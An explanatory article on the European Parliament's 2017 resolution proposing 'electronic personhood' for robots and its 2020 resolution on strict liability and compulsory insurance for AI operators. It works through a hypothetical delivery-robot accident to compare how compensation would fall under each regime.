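# The European Parliament on electronic personhood (2017) and strict liability for AI operators (2020)

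## Who pays when a machine causes harm, and how the Parliament asks for a law

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017, is the first of two resolutions in which the European Union's directly elected assembly asked for new rules on who should pay when robots or artificial intelligence (AI) cause harm. Neither resolution had the force of law. The first is best known for one of the six options it listed, which was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic person" and make them responsible for making good the damage they cause. In the second, adopted in October 2020, the Parliament instead held that AI systems did not need legal personality. It said that whoever operates a high-risk system should pay for the harm it causes, even after taking every care, and should carry insurance for that purpose.

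Both texts concern civil liability, the part of the law that determines whether an injured person gets compensation and from whom. In the EU this is mostly national law. In 2018 the European Commission set up an independent panel, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. According to its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the member states' rules on accidental harm remained largely unharmonised, with defective products as one of the few exceptions.

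### How the Parliament asks for a law

The right to propose EU legislation belongs almost entirely to the Commission, the EU's executive, whereas in most countries a member of parliament can introduce a bill. The Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, amend the Commission's proposals and adopt or reject them. A European Parliament fact sheet lists a few exceptions, such as the rules on the Parliament's composition and its members' duties, but liability for robots is not one of them.

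The Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law under *Article 225* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The request needs a majority of the Parliament's "component Members", meaning everyone who holds a seat, not only those who vote. If the Commission doesn't submit a proposal, it must tell the Parliament why.

The Commission has no obligation to act on the Parliament's requests for legislation, as the Parliament pointed out in *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, a press release of June 2022. The Parliament has long resented this. A European Parliament summary records that most of the requests adopted since 2011 had produced no appropriate proposal by 2019. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the newly elected President of the Commission, pledged to answer such requests with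 a legislative act, as European Sources Online's *Parliament’s right of legislative initiative* recounts. The 2020 request therefore had better prospects on paper than the 2017 one, though her pledge did not commit the Commission to proposing the law the Parliament wanted.

The two requests also differed in form, as the Parliament asked for a directive in 2017 and a regulation in 2020. A directive binds each member state to a result and leaves the national legislature to write the law that achieves it, whereas a regulation applies directly throughout the EU. Wendehorst (2022), a Vienna law professor who also co-wrote the 2019 expert report, gives these definitions in *AI liability in Europe*. A directive can therefore take years to become national law. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), known as the Product Liability Directive, gave governments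 three years to change their own law. Ireland passed its *Liability For Defective Products Act, 1991* about three years after the deadline, and France took until May 1998.

### The kinds of liability

Traditionally, people have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, such as when a driver reads a message at the wheel and knocks down a cyclist. Under this fault-based liability, the injured person usually has to prove what care the defendant owed, that the defendant failed to take it, and that this failure caused the injury. A few countries, including Hungary and Estonia, presume fault and require the defendant to disprove it.

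Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm however careful they were. If a dog bites a passer-by, the French Civil Code makes the owner pay even if the animal had strayed or escaped, as a Université d'Orléans law course explains. From the nineteenth century onwards, legislators applied the same idea to trains, cars, power lines and other useful things that occasionally hurt people even when their owners are careful, and in return they often capped the compensation. Wendehorst notes that in the vast majority of EU countries the owner of a motor vehicle is strictly liable and must carry insurance, so an injured cyclist's compensation will rarely depend on whether the driver was paying attention. The victim must still prove the damage and a causal link between the robot's harmful functioning and that damage, as the European Parliament put it in paragraph 54 of its 2017 resolution.

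Under product liability law, the producer of a kettle that explodes must pay for the harm without any proof of carelessness, but only if the kettle was defective. Under Article 4 of the 1985 directive, which the EU has since replaced with a 2024 version, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect, and the causal relationship between them. Article 6 defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, taking all the circumstances into account. Article 7 gives the producer several defences, two of which matter a good deal for robots. The producer avoids liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, or that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed it. Member states were free to exclude the second defence, but most kept it.

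Under vicarious liability, an employer who has done nothing wrong may still have to pay when an employee negligently hurts somebody on the job. National laws differ widely. Article 1242 of the French Civil Code, in the version that French Business Law reproduces, makes employers liable for harm their employees cause in doing their jobs. A German employer can avoid liability by showing due care in choosing and supervising the employee. Austrian law, broadly, holds employers liable only if the helper was unfit for the work or known to be dangerous.

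All of these rules require a defendant, but the defendant need not be human. A company is a legal person, which means it holds rights and duties in its own name. It can own a warehouse, sign a contract and be sued, and its shareholders do not normally have to pay its debts. A robot in 2017 was property, not a legal person, so nobody could sue it.

### The gap argument

In recitals Z to AI of the 2017 resolution, the lettered statements that come before the requests, the Parliament explained why it thought these rules might fail. Its argument, with the repetition removed, is as follows.

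1. Robots that learn from experience take "quasi-independent decisions" (recital Z) and behave with a certain degree of unpredictability (recital AI).
2. Ordinary liability rules cover a robot's harmful act where someone can trace it to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it (recital AD).
3. The Product Liability Directive helps only a victim who can prove the damage, the defect and the causal link (recital AH).
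4. A person whom such a robot injures may therefore go unpaid.

The European Parliament put the conclusion more strongly than that. In recital AF it wrote that where a robot can take autonomous decisions the traditional rules "will not suffice", because they would not identify the party who must pay. (Recital AG makes a parallel complaint about machines that negotiate and conclude contracts, which is of no concern to a stranger hurt in the street.)

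The conclusion does not follow when stated so strongly. In Recital AD, the Parliament itself concedes that the law could already hold manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable for what a robot does. In countries with such a rule, they can be liable even if nobody could have foreseen the robot's behaviour, because foreseeability is a test for fault. The Parliament also misstated the law in Recital AH, where it wrote that the 1985 directive covers only manufacturing defects. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a robot can be defective because of its design. Unpredictability does not always excuse the people involved either. A firm that sends a machine it cannot predict onto a crowded pavement has arguably been careless, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies raised this question about the decision to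 deploy a self-learning system.

The remaining problem is proof. The same experts compared two smoke detectors that fail to sound. An inspection may well find a fault in the wiring, but to find one in the firmware, someone has to analyse the code and its fit with the hardware. If the system has since modified itself by learning, even costly specialists may not be able to explain its behaviour. According to The Parliament Magazine, Carlos Moedas, the commissioner who answered for the Commission in the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, similarly said that the complexity of digital technologies made it particularly hard to determine who is liable. The experts' overall finding in 2019 was much narrower than recital AF. They found that national laws gave victims of the new technologies at least basic protection, but that some victims might still get too little compensation or none.

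Strict liability is narrower in some countries than in others. Several member states, including Italy, Hungary and Croatia, have a general rule for dangerous activities or things, though their courts interpret it quite differently. France's rule covers all things, dangerous or not. Delebecque, in *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, traces it to the spread of industrial machinery, when injured workers struggled to prove that their employers had been at fault. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, applied the Civil Code's words on things in a person's keeping to a boiler explosion that had killed a mechanic. As in the problem the Parliament described in 2017, a machine had done harm and the victim's side could not show whose carelessness had caused it. Today a person harmed by a thing need not prove fault. The thing's keeper, the person who has the use, direction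 and control of it, must pay unless he can show force majeure (roughly, an irresistible and unforeseeable event) or the victim's own fault.

French lawyers disagree about how well this suits AI. Albaric and Juncker (2022), in *Robotics law*, think the existing regimes are adequate, at least until "true intelligences" appear. Éditions ENI's *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA* is less confident, describing the rule on things as helpful but incomplete because liability depends on use, direction and control. When several companies are involved in a self-learning system, it may be unclear who controls it.

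### Two injured pedestrians

In a hypothetical case, a courier firm sends an autonomous robot along city pavements to deliver parcels. One company built the robot and another continuously updates its software. The robot injures two pedestrians, and nobody can show what went wrong. Medical costs and lost earnings come to 1.8 million euros for the first pedestrian and 1.2 million for the second, 3 million in all.

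If a human courier had ridden a bicycle into the two pedestrians, they would probably have had little trouble getting compensation. People who ride into pedestrians have usually been careless, and in many countries the courier's employer would have had to pay as well. If a robot had hit them in 2017, each would have had to choose among claims that were less likely to succeed. The following applies to both pedestrians, since their claims differ only in amount.

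The obvious defendant is the courier firm. In a country that relied on fault, the pedestrian would have had to prove that the firm breached a duty of care, for instance by using the robot for a task it was not designed for or by failing to monitor or maintain it, and that this breach caused the injury. An unexplained accident does not prove either. Even if the law presumed fault, the claim would still have failed if the firm could show that it had bought a suitable machine and looked after it properly. The pedestrian could instead have argued that the firm was vicariously liable because the robot was doing an employee's job, but Wendehorst reports that many courts refuse to extend the rules on human helpers to machines.

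The pedestrian would have relied on the Product Liability Directive to claim against the builder. The damage is easy to prove. To show a defect, a lawyer could reasonably argue that people on a pavement are entitled to expect a delivery robot not to run them down, and some courts accept a typical sequence of events as provisional proof when the exact sequence cannot be established. But the builder has a stronger defence than the maker of a kettle would, because another company has been changing the robot's software since the sale. The builder can argue that any defect probably arose after the sale, and Article 7 requires it to show only that this is probable.

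To claim against the company behind the updates without proving fault, the pedestrian would have needed its software to count as a product. The Council of the European Communities defined a product in Article 2 as a movable thing or electricity. Whether that included software was an open question in 2017, especially for over-the-air updates. If it did not, the pedestrian would again have had to prove fault, this time in the code of a company they had never dealt with. Article 5 would have let the pedestrian recover the full amount from either company if both were liable for the same damage, but it does not help a claimant who cannot establish that either is liable.

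In France, by contrast, the pedestrian would have had to prove the injury and show that the robot, a thing in the courier firm's keeping, was the instrument of it. The firm might have argued that the company supplying the updates was really in control. That defence has some support, since some French writers distinguish the keeping of a thing's structure from the keeping of its behaviour. But French courts generally treat an owner as the keeper for as long as he can control how others use the thing. Delebecque gives the example of a lawnmower's owner who had entrusted it to somebody else. If a court had classed the robot as a motor vehicle, the pedestrian could have relied on the separate French statute on traffic accidents, which also requires no proof of fault.

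So a pedestrian hurt in France could well have won the full 1.8 million euros, while one hurt by the same model of robot in a country without such a rule might have won nothing. Even a pedestrian who won might not have been paid. EU law in 2017 required liability insurance for motor vehicles, aircraft and ships carrying passengers, but not for a pavement robot that fell outside those categories, and a small courier firm may not have 3 million euros.

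## The 2017 resolution on electronic persons and the 2018 open letter against it

The electronic person first appeared in a draft by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist on the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. She was the rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's text and defends it before the full Parliament. Her draft of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), went far beyond liability. She wanted companies to disclose how many robots they used and how much they saved in social security contributions, and she invited governments to consider a general basic income. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, records 926 amendments. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), followed on 27 January,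 three weeks before the plenary vote.

### From the draft to the adopted text

In the draft, the most sophisticated robots would have become electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage they caused. The adopted clause omits the rights and describes electronic persons only as "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members also added the words "in the long run", and they added "possibly" to the draft's statement that electronic personality would apply where robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

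Members made an equally important change to the paragraph on dividing responsibility among the people involved. Delvaux had proposed that the more a robot could learn or act by itself, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". A company could then have reduced its liability by building a less controllable machine. The European Parliament reversed this in paragraph 56 of the resolution, so that greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer. The paragraph adds that, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

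The draft also made strict liability the rule, but in paragraphs 53 to 55 the Parliament let the Commission choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach". The latter holds liable whoever can minimise the risk and deal with its consequences, whether or not that person was negligent.

The committee had received expert advice against electronic persons well before the vote. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, considered the idea unhelpful and inappropriate in *European civil law rules in robotics*, her 2016 study for the committee. She could not see how a machine with no will of its own could take part in legal life without a human acting for it. Her advice may have influenced the softer wording, but the committee kept the option.

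Members of nearly every political family objected to electronic personhood in the plenary debate on 15 February 2017. The European Parliament's transcript, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), has a Polish title and gives the speeches in their original languages. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called electronic persons pure science fiction. Jan Philipp Albrecht, speaking for the Greens, wanted a natural or legal person behind every decision a robot takes. Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech conservative, did not want to add a third kind of person to European civil law without a much longer debate. Marijana Petir, a Croatian Christian Democrat, had tabled amendments against the new status, but the clause remained.

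The Parliament has published two tallies of the final vote. The European Parliament legislative observatory gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The press release, which the European Parliament (2017) issued on the afternoon of the vote, gives 396, 123 and 85, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 27 roll-call votes on amendments and single passages before the vote on the whole text, so the tallies could easily have been mixed up. The press figures are probably right, since the press service released them within two hours of the end of the sitting. Both tallies exceed the 376 votes, out of 751 seats, needed for a request under Article 225.

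Delvaux was nonetheless unhappy with the result. Agence Europe quotes her complaint that a coalition of the right had refused an open debate. The article's headline is about basic income, which the plenary had removed from the resolution.

### The six options in paragraph 59

The Parliament did not ask the Commission to create electronic persons. In paragraph 59 it asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions when it assessed the impact of a future law, and it listed six:

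- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund, which would pay where insurance did not cover the damage, among other purposes;
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a fund or joins others in taking out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee when a robot goes on the market and regular contributions during its lifetime;
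- (e) an EU register in which each robot's number would lead to its fund, the names of the contributors and the limits of its liability for damage to property;
- (f) in the long run, the status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

Option (b) is puzzling as adopted because the European Parliament wrote that the fund "would not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation" where insurance was missing, but named no other purpose. The missing half is in Delvaux's draft, where the fund would also have received investments, donations and payments "made to smart autonomous robots for their services", so the robots could have had an income. By deleting those words, members removed the only suggestion of how an electronic person might get money other than through contributions from the companies around it.

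Option (c) also changed from the draft, where the limit applied only to property damage. A person could claim no more than the fund held for a car dented by a robot, but faced no such limit for a broken leg. The adopted option omits this distinction, but paragraph 52 preserves much of it. There the Parliament insisted that, except for property damage, a future law should not restrict the extent of compensation merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. To follow both paragraphs, the Commission would have had to reconcile limited liability for contributors with full compensation for the injured.

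### If the pedestrians could sue the robot

Suppose that option (f) had become law before the courier firm's robot injured the two pedestrians, whose losses come to 1.8 million and 1.2 million euros. They could sue the robot itself. If the law made it answerable for any damage it caused, as the wording suggests, they would not have to find out whether the courier firm, the builder or the company behind the updates had made a mistake. That would help them when nobody can explain the accident. Someone would still have to receive the court papers, instruct a lawyer and pay the judgment, and the Parliament did not say who.

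The robot has no money. A court might order its sale, but a used delivery robot would cover very little of a 3 million euro debt, so the money would have to come from a fund. If the three companies have paid in 1 million euros, dividing it in proportion to the losses gives the first pedestrian 600,000 euros and the second 400,000, and leaves 2 million unpaid.

Option (f) leaves open whether the pedestrians could recover the rest from the companies, and most of the dispute about electronic persons is over this question. If the robot's liability were added to everyone else's, the pedestrians could sue the robot as well and would lose nothing, though they would still have to prove fault or a defect to get the remaining 2 million. If the robot's liability replaced the companies', they would get only their 1 million. A pedestrian in France, who could already sue the courier firm as keeper of the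 robot, would then probably be worse off than before.

If the companies put 3 million euros into the fund, they would be paying for the accident, just as they would under a law that made one of them strictly liable and required insurance. Insurance would also be cheaper than a separate fund for each robot. If there were 1,000 such robots and one accident of this size a year, an insurer could cover the losses by collecting about 3,000 euros per robot each year, plus its costs and a margin for bad years. The owners would have to set aside 3 billion euros to give every robot its own 3 million. The shared funds in option (d) would avoid that problem, but a shared fund that collects regular contributions and compensates victims is effectively insurance.

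Insurance alone would not be enough either, because an ordinary liability policy pays only what the insured person owes. The pedestrians would still need a rule that made somebody liable without proof of fault.

### The open letter

In early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI and robotics. Nevejans (2018) feared that the strategy would include legal personality for autonomous robots, and wrote an open letter to the Commission, modelled on one of Elon Musk's, to stop what she called "this drift". She was by then also a member of the ethics committee of the French national research centre, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). The blog dates her letter to March, while TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates it to 5 April.

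The letter stayed open for signature, so press reports give different numbers of signatories. Euronews (2018) reported on 13 April that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed. TechSPARK reported 156 signatories in May, and UP' Magazine later reported 220. The letter had 257 by 8 June.

The signatories first argued that the Parliament had justified electronic persons with the false claim that liability for damage would be impossible to prove. They said this claim overvalued what even the best robots could do and reflected a picture of robots distorted by films and sensational announcements. *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, in The Irish Times, quotes them as also blaming "a superficial understanding" of unpredictability and self-learning.

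The open letter's account of what machines cannot do was fair for the robots of 2018, but the Parliament had asked for rules on developments foreseeable over 10 to 15 years, and had put electronic persons in "the long run". The objection also gets weaker as machines improve. The signatories had a better point about proof. A robot's owner need not become harder to find as the robot becomes far more capable, and if it is hard to show what went wrong inside the machine, a legislature can change what the victim has to prove.

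### Which kind of person?

The signatories also argued that no existing model of legal status would suit a robot. A robot treated as a natural person, meaning a human being, would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with human rights law. If it were treated as a company, it would need humans to represent and direct it, as UP' Magazine reports. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would need a human trustee and would be too complicated to solve the liability problem.

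The human rights objection is the weakest of these, because a legal person need not have every right that a human has. A company cannot vote, marry or claim a right to bodily integrity. In the plenary debate, Arne Gericke, a German conservative, called robot personality a bioethical "no-go", and Evelyn Regner, an Austrian social democrat, reminded him that companies have legal personality too. Members had moved the proposal further from the human model by deleting "specific rights" from Delvaux's draft. They could not have removed every right, because a robot that must pay compensation has to be able to own the money, and a fair trial requires that somebody can defend it in court. Companies ordinarily have these rights, and granting them to robots would not threaten anyone's dignity.

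The comparison with companies is more difficult. José Bové, a French Green, told the plenary that the law of persons had so far covered only humans or groups of humans. That isn't quite right, since many countries recognise foundations, which consist of assets with a purpose and have no members. But humans run foundations, and a legislature could likewise require each electronic person to have a human administrator. Option (e) already provided for a register with the contributors' names. This answers the objection as a matter of legal technique, but it also removes much of the reason for having electronic persons. If a public register names the companies behind the robot, the law can let the pedestrians sue one of them.

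### Would the makers escape?

Several members of the Parliament had already made what seems the most serious objection, that electronic personality would let manufacturers escape liability. Gilles Lebreton, speaking for a far-right group, said it would free both manufacturers and users from all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies. He wanted to go no further than compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund. Petir likewise predicted that makers and owners would deny responsibility for their robots, and Gericke did not want a car to become a legal person whose manufacturer nobody could sue.

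Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the legal case against electronic personhood in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but worry that nobody could effectively hold such a person to account and that humans would use it as a shield. Organisations have shielded their members in a similar way. The International Tin Council, through which governments supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The English courts held that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member states, because the Council was a separate legal person and the debts were its own.

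The reply is that the law need not let companies use an electronic person to escape liability. Option (f) does not rule out holding the companies liable as well, and paragraph 56 keeps responsibility with a human for now. But if the companies remain liable for everything, the electronic person adds little beyond a fund. The Commission's expert group reached much the same view in its 2019 report, finding legal personality unnecessary for liability purposes. It also warned that an electronic person would need assets. This would in effect cap what victims could recover from it and encourage them to pursue the people behind it anyway.

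Some lawyers see a more limited use for the idea. Andrea Bertolini, in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, denies that a machine could deserve personality because of what it is. He leaves room for granting it to some class of machines for practical reasons, as the law does for companies. One such reason would be to keep a pool of assets separate from the property of those who paid into it. Ugo Pagallo, in *Vital, Sophia, and Co.* (2018), would rule out full personhood for the foreseeable future but consider a narrower legal agency for robots in business. He has elsewhere compared this to the Roman *peculium*, a sum that a master let a slave trade with. The slave's trading partners could generally recover no more than that sum from the master.

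That model suits contracts better than accidents, because the pedestrians could not choose whether to deal with the robot. A business can look up a robot in a register, see that its fund holds 50,000 euros, and refuse to sell it goods worth 200,000.

Delvaux never defended electronic persons as the best solution. She told the plenary that robots are not human and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. She wanted victims to be compensated, whether through strict liability or risk management, and described the report as the start of a debate. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), she described the personhood clause the same way. The wording of paragraph 59 supports this account, since even her draft only asked the Commission to explore the options. She went further in the draft's recitals, however, where she called it "more and more urgent" to address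 whether robots should have a legal status.

Moedas told the plenary that the proposals needed broader consultation and in-depth analysis before the Commission could draw conclusions about legislation. The strategy the Commission published on 25 April 2018 did not propose electronic persons, and in 2020 the Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI.

The debate over AI personhood has continued, with more attention to software agents than to robots. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can confer separately to solve practical problems, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. For example, this could give people who contract with an AI agent an identifiable party to sanction. Pope Leo XIV, by contrast, told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights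 or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

The case for personhood is probably strongest where an agent holds money and nobody can find its owner. Admiralty law has long dealt with a similar problem by letting claimants sue a ship and have it sold, even if the owner is out of reach. The courier robot is much easier to deal with, because the firm that sent it out is known and can be sued.

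## The 2020 resolution on strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) divided members far less than the robotics resolution had. According to a Parliament summary, they adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. The robotics resolution had only listed options, but this one annexed a complete draft regulation of fifteen articles and asked the Commission to propose a law along those lines.

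In paragraph 7 the Parliament wrote that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they do nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It accepted that an injured person may be unable to trace the harm to a particular human decision, but said the law can get round this by making the people who create, maintain or control the risk pay for the harm that results. Nobody then needs to find out who made the mistake, because the legislature has already named who must pay. This is a retreat from the Parliament's 2017 claim that traditional rules would not identify that party.

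Voss (2020), in his draft *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, gave a different reason. He thought any discussion of legal personality "obsolete" because most AI systems did rather trivial things and were nothing like the conscious robots in films. His reason gets weaker as the systems improve, whereas the reason in paragraph 7 still applies so long as humans decide to deploy them.

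The Parliament compared the person who controls an AI system with the owner of a car. (Voss's draft had "a car or pet".) Both expose strangers to a danger for their own benefit, so both should pay when it injures someone. The comparison fits a machine that drives itself less well, a difficulty the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies discussed at length in 2019. Human error used to cause most road accidents, but if faulty technology causes most of them in future, the producer will often be able to prevent them at the lowest cost. On the other hand, the owner still decides when, where and why to use the machine, and producers who had to carry the insurance would pass its cost on to owners in the price. The experts therefore replaced the word "owner" with "operator", and allowed for a machine to have more than one.

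### Frontend and backend operators

The Parliament took its two kinds of operator, frontend and backend, from the expert group. The experts defined the frontend operator as the person who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, and the backend operator as the person who continuously defines its features and provides essential, ongoing support. Under the Parliament's definitions, a frontend operator need only have "a degree of control" over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefit from that operation. The Parliament also added a requirement that the backend operator supply data. In the running example, the courier firm is the frontend operator, and the company that continuously updates the robot's software is probably the backend operator.

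*AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary on the resolution, finds the second definition problematic. The commentary asks whether a company that defines a system's features and supports it every day would still be a backend operator if it bought the data from a broker. Excluding such a company would be odd, since a company that buys map data and sends them to its robots does provide data.

More importantly, the Parliament departed from the experts' proposal that only the operator with more control over the risk should be strictly liable. Under that proposal, the pedestrians would have had to work out which company that was, much as a French claimant may have to argue about who was the robot's keeper. Article 11 of the draft regulation makes all operators jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them. The operators then divide the compensation among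 themselves in proportion to their control.

Article 3(d) makes a large exception by counting a backend operator as an operator only if the Product Liability Directive does not already cover its liability. The company behind the updates could therefore argue that it was a producer, and that the pedestrians must prove a defect. Voss's draft had left all backend operators to the rules for producers. Members added them to the proposal, but in paragraph 8 they also asked the Commission to widen the directive's definition of "producer" to include backend operators. If the Commission had followed both requests, few backend operators would have remained strictly liable. The pedestrians would still have had their claim against the courier firm.

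### What the injured person would have to prove

Under Article 4, the operator of a high-risk system is strictly liable for harm caused by an activity, device or process driven by the system. The pedestrians would have to prove their injuries and that the robot caused them, but not that it was defective or that an employee was careless. The firm could not defend itself by showing that it had taken every care or that the robot had acted autonomously. It would escape liability only in a case of force majeure or if a pedestrian was solely to blame. If a pedestrian was partly to blame, Article 10 would reduce the compensation.

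Members did not define force majeure, which could matter if somebody hacks an AI system. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 8(3) makes the operator pay when the hacker is untraceable or has no money. Article 4, which covers high-risk systems, has no such rule, so their operators could try to argue that an attack was force majeure.

A claim for death or injury expires 30 years after the harm. A claim for property damage or economic loss expires 10 years after the damage or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first.

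Vicarious liability would have been a less radical way to hold the courier firm liable, but in many countries it requires the employee to have done something wrong, and it is hard to say what counts as wrong for a machine. The expert group reached no final conclusion on this, but it preferred to judge the machine by the standard for a human helper until machines become better than humans at avoiding harm, and after that by comparable machines on the market. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, the misconduct is easy to establish. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, misconduct depends on whether the hospital should have bought a better robot. Under Article 4 the pedestrians would not have to prove misconduct, because the firm would owe them compensation even if its robot was the safest on sale.

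### The two pedestrians and the cap

Suppose the regulation is in force, the Commission has classed delivery robots as high-risk, and both the courier firm and the company behind the updates count as operators. The pedestrians' losses of 1.8 million and 1.2 million euros consist of medical costs and lost earnings, which Article 6 covers. But Article 5 limits compensation for death and injury to 2 million euros, and it reduces claims proportionally when several people are hurt in the same operation. The claims total 3 million, so each is reduced by a third, leaving the first pedestrian with 1.2 million and the second with 800,000.

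They can collect the whole 2 million from the courier firm. If a court then finds that the other company had three quarters of the control over the risk, the firm can recover 1.5 million from it. If that company is insolvent, the firm bears the loss. The firm may also have a claim against the builder if the robot was defective.

Voss's draft set the cap at 10 million euros for injuries and 2 million for property damage, which would have made it much less of a problem. Members cut these limits to 2 million and 1 million. The 1 million limit also applies to "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Voss had left such harm out because he thought other laws, such as those on discrimination, dealt with it better.

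It is unclear whether members meant the two pedestrians to share one limit. Voss had written "maximum total amount" for one or several people. Members changed this to a maximum for "an affected person", and recital 16 also describes the ceiling as applying to the harm of a single person. If the limit applies per person, each pedestrian could claim up to 2 million and both would be paid in full. But members kept the rule on proportional reduction, which has little purpose unless the victims share a total. Article 6(2) contains another apparent slip, inherited from Voss, which places non-fatal injuries under the ceiling for property damage. The Commission would have had to correct both slips.

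A shared limit of 2 million is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution, which opposed restricting compensation for injuries merely because a non-human agent had caused them. The 2020 resolution contains much the same principle. Recital J calls for the same level of protection whether or not AI is involved, and recital 5 of the draft regulation refers to a right to "full compensation". Yet the pedestrians could have claimed all 3 million if a careless human courier had injured them.

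A defender of the cap could reply that it applies because the liability is strict, not because the defendant used a machine. Many national strict liability laws also have caps. This is fair as long as a victim who can prove carelessness may still claim the rest, as the expert group wanted. Article 2(3) of the draft preserves claims under contracts and under rules on product liability, consumer protection and several other subjects, but the list does not include ordinary negligence. Article 4(5) also gives the regulation priority over national laws that conflict with it on which AI systems are subject to strict liability. A pedestrian in France, who could have sought the full 1.8 million from the robot's keeper, might therefore have received 1.2 million.

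*AI and Civil Liability* identifies a further anomaly, that a victim could recover more from the operator of an ordinary system than from the operator of a dangerous one. National law determines compensation for systems that are not high-risk, and in countries such as France and Belgium it may be more generous. The commentary also contrasts the caps with the Product Liability Directive, which it describes, not quite accurately, as having no ceiling. Article 16 of the 1985 directive let member states limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items to an amount no lower than 70 million ECU, the euro's predecessor. Recital 16 of the regulation justifies the lower figure on the ground that a defect can affect a whole product line, whereas the regulation deals with a single operation. This explains a cap below 70 million, but not the reduction from 10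 million to 2 million.

### Could operators get insurance?

The best argument for a cap is that it makes insurance easier to buy. Article 4(4) requires the frontend operator to insure the system's operation and the backend operator to insure its services, up to the amounts in the regulation. Existing compulsory cover and voluntary corporate insurance funds count if they are sufficient. But insurers set premiums partly from past claims, and new technology has none. The expert group warned that if no insurer will cover a risk, compulsory insurance can amount to a ban on the technology. It suggested that a cap, or letting operators provide some other financial security, could partly solve the problem.

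If 1,000 robots together cause one accident like the pedestrians' each year, a 2 million euro cap lowers the premium from about 3,000 euros per robot to 2,000, before the insurer's costs. Each robot's owner then saves 1,000 euros a year, and the two pedestrians together lose 1 million. Insurers worry more about the rare accident that injures dozens of people, and Voss's 10 million euro cap would also have limited the payout for that.

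Voss was confident that the market would develop whatever cover was needed, but members were less sure. In paragraph 25 they predicted that, if the Commission left compulsory insurance entirely to the market, operators would face disproportionately high premiums and choose the cheapest policy over the best one. They asked the Commission to work with insurers on data and new models. But like Voss, they rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme, which he considered an unnecessary burden on taxpayers.

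That leaves a gap that car insurance does not have, because EU law provides for a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. The expert group recommended a similar fund wherever insurance for new technology became compulsory. The Parliament only encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as accidents whose cost far exceeds the caps. If the courier firm had ignored its duty to insure and then gone bankrupt, the pedestrians would have depended on finding a solvent backend operator. A fund paid for by insurers could have compensated them without public money.

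The Parliament argued that clear rules would benefit the economy by helping small companies raise capital and making the public more willing to accept AI. The resolution cites a study by the Parliament's research service on the economic value of EU action. But recital E made a careful impact assessment a condition of further legislation. That was sensible, because without claims data nobody could know how many accidents there would be or how high premiums would be.

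### The empty list

Strict liability and compulsory insurance would apply only to the systems listed in the regulation's annex, which the Parliament left blank. Voss had proposed five entries: unmanned aircraft, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous devices for cleaning public places. Even his list might not have covered the courier robot, because he placed autonomous robots in the "assistance" sector, not in transport. In the EPP Group press release *Strict liability rules for high risk AI systems*, issued by his political group, Voss did give parcel delivery drones as an example of a high-risk system. The expert group had also considered delivery robots suitable for strict liability if they were heavy and fast enough and operated near the public.

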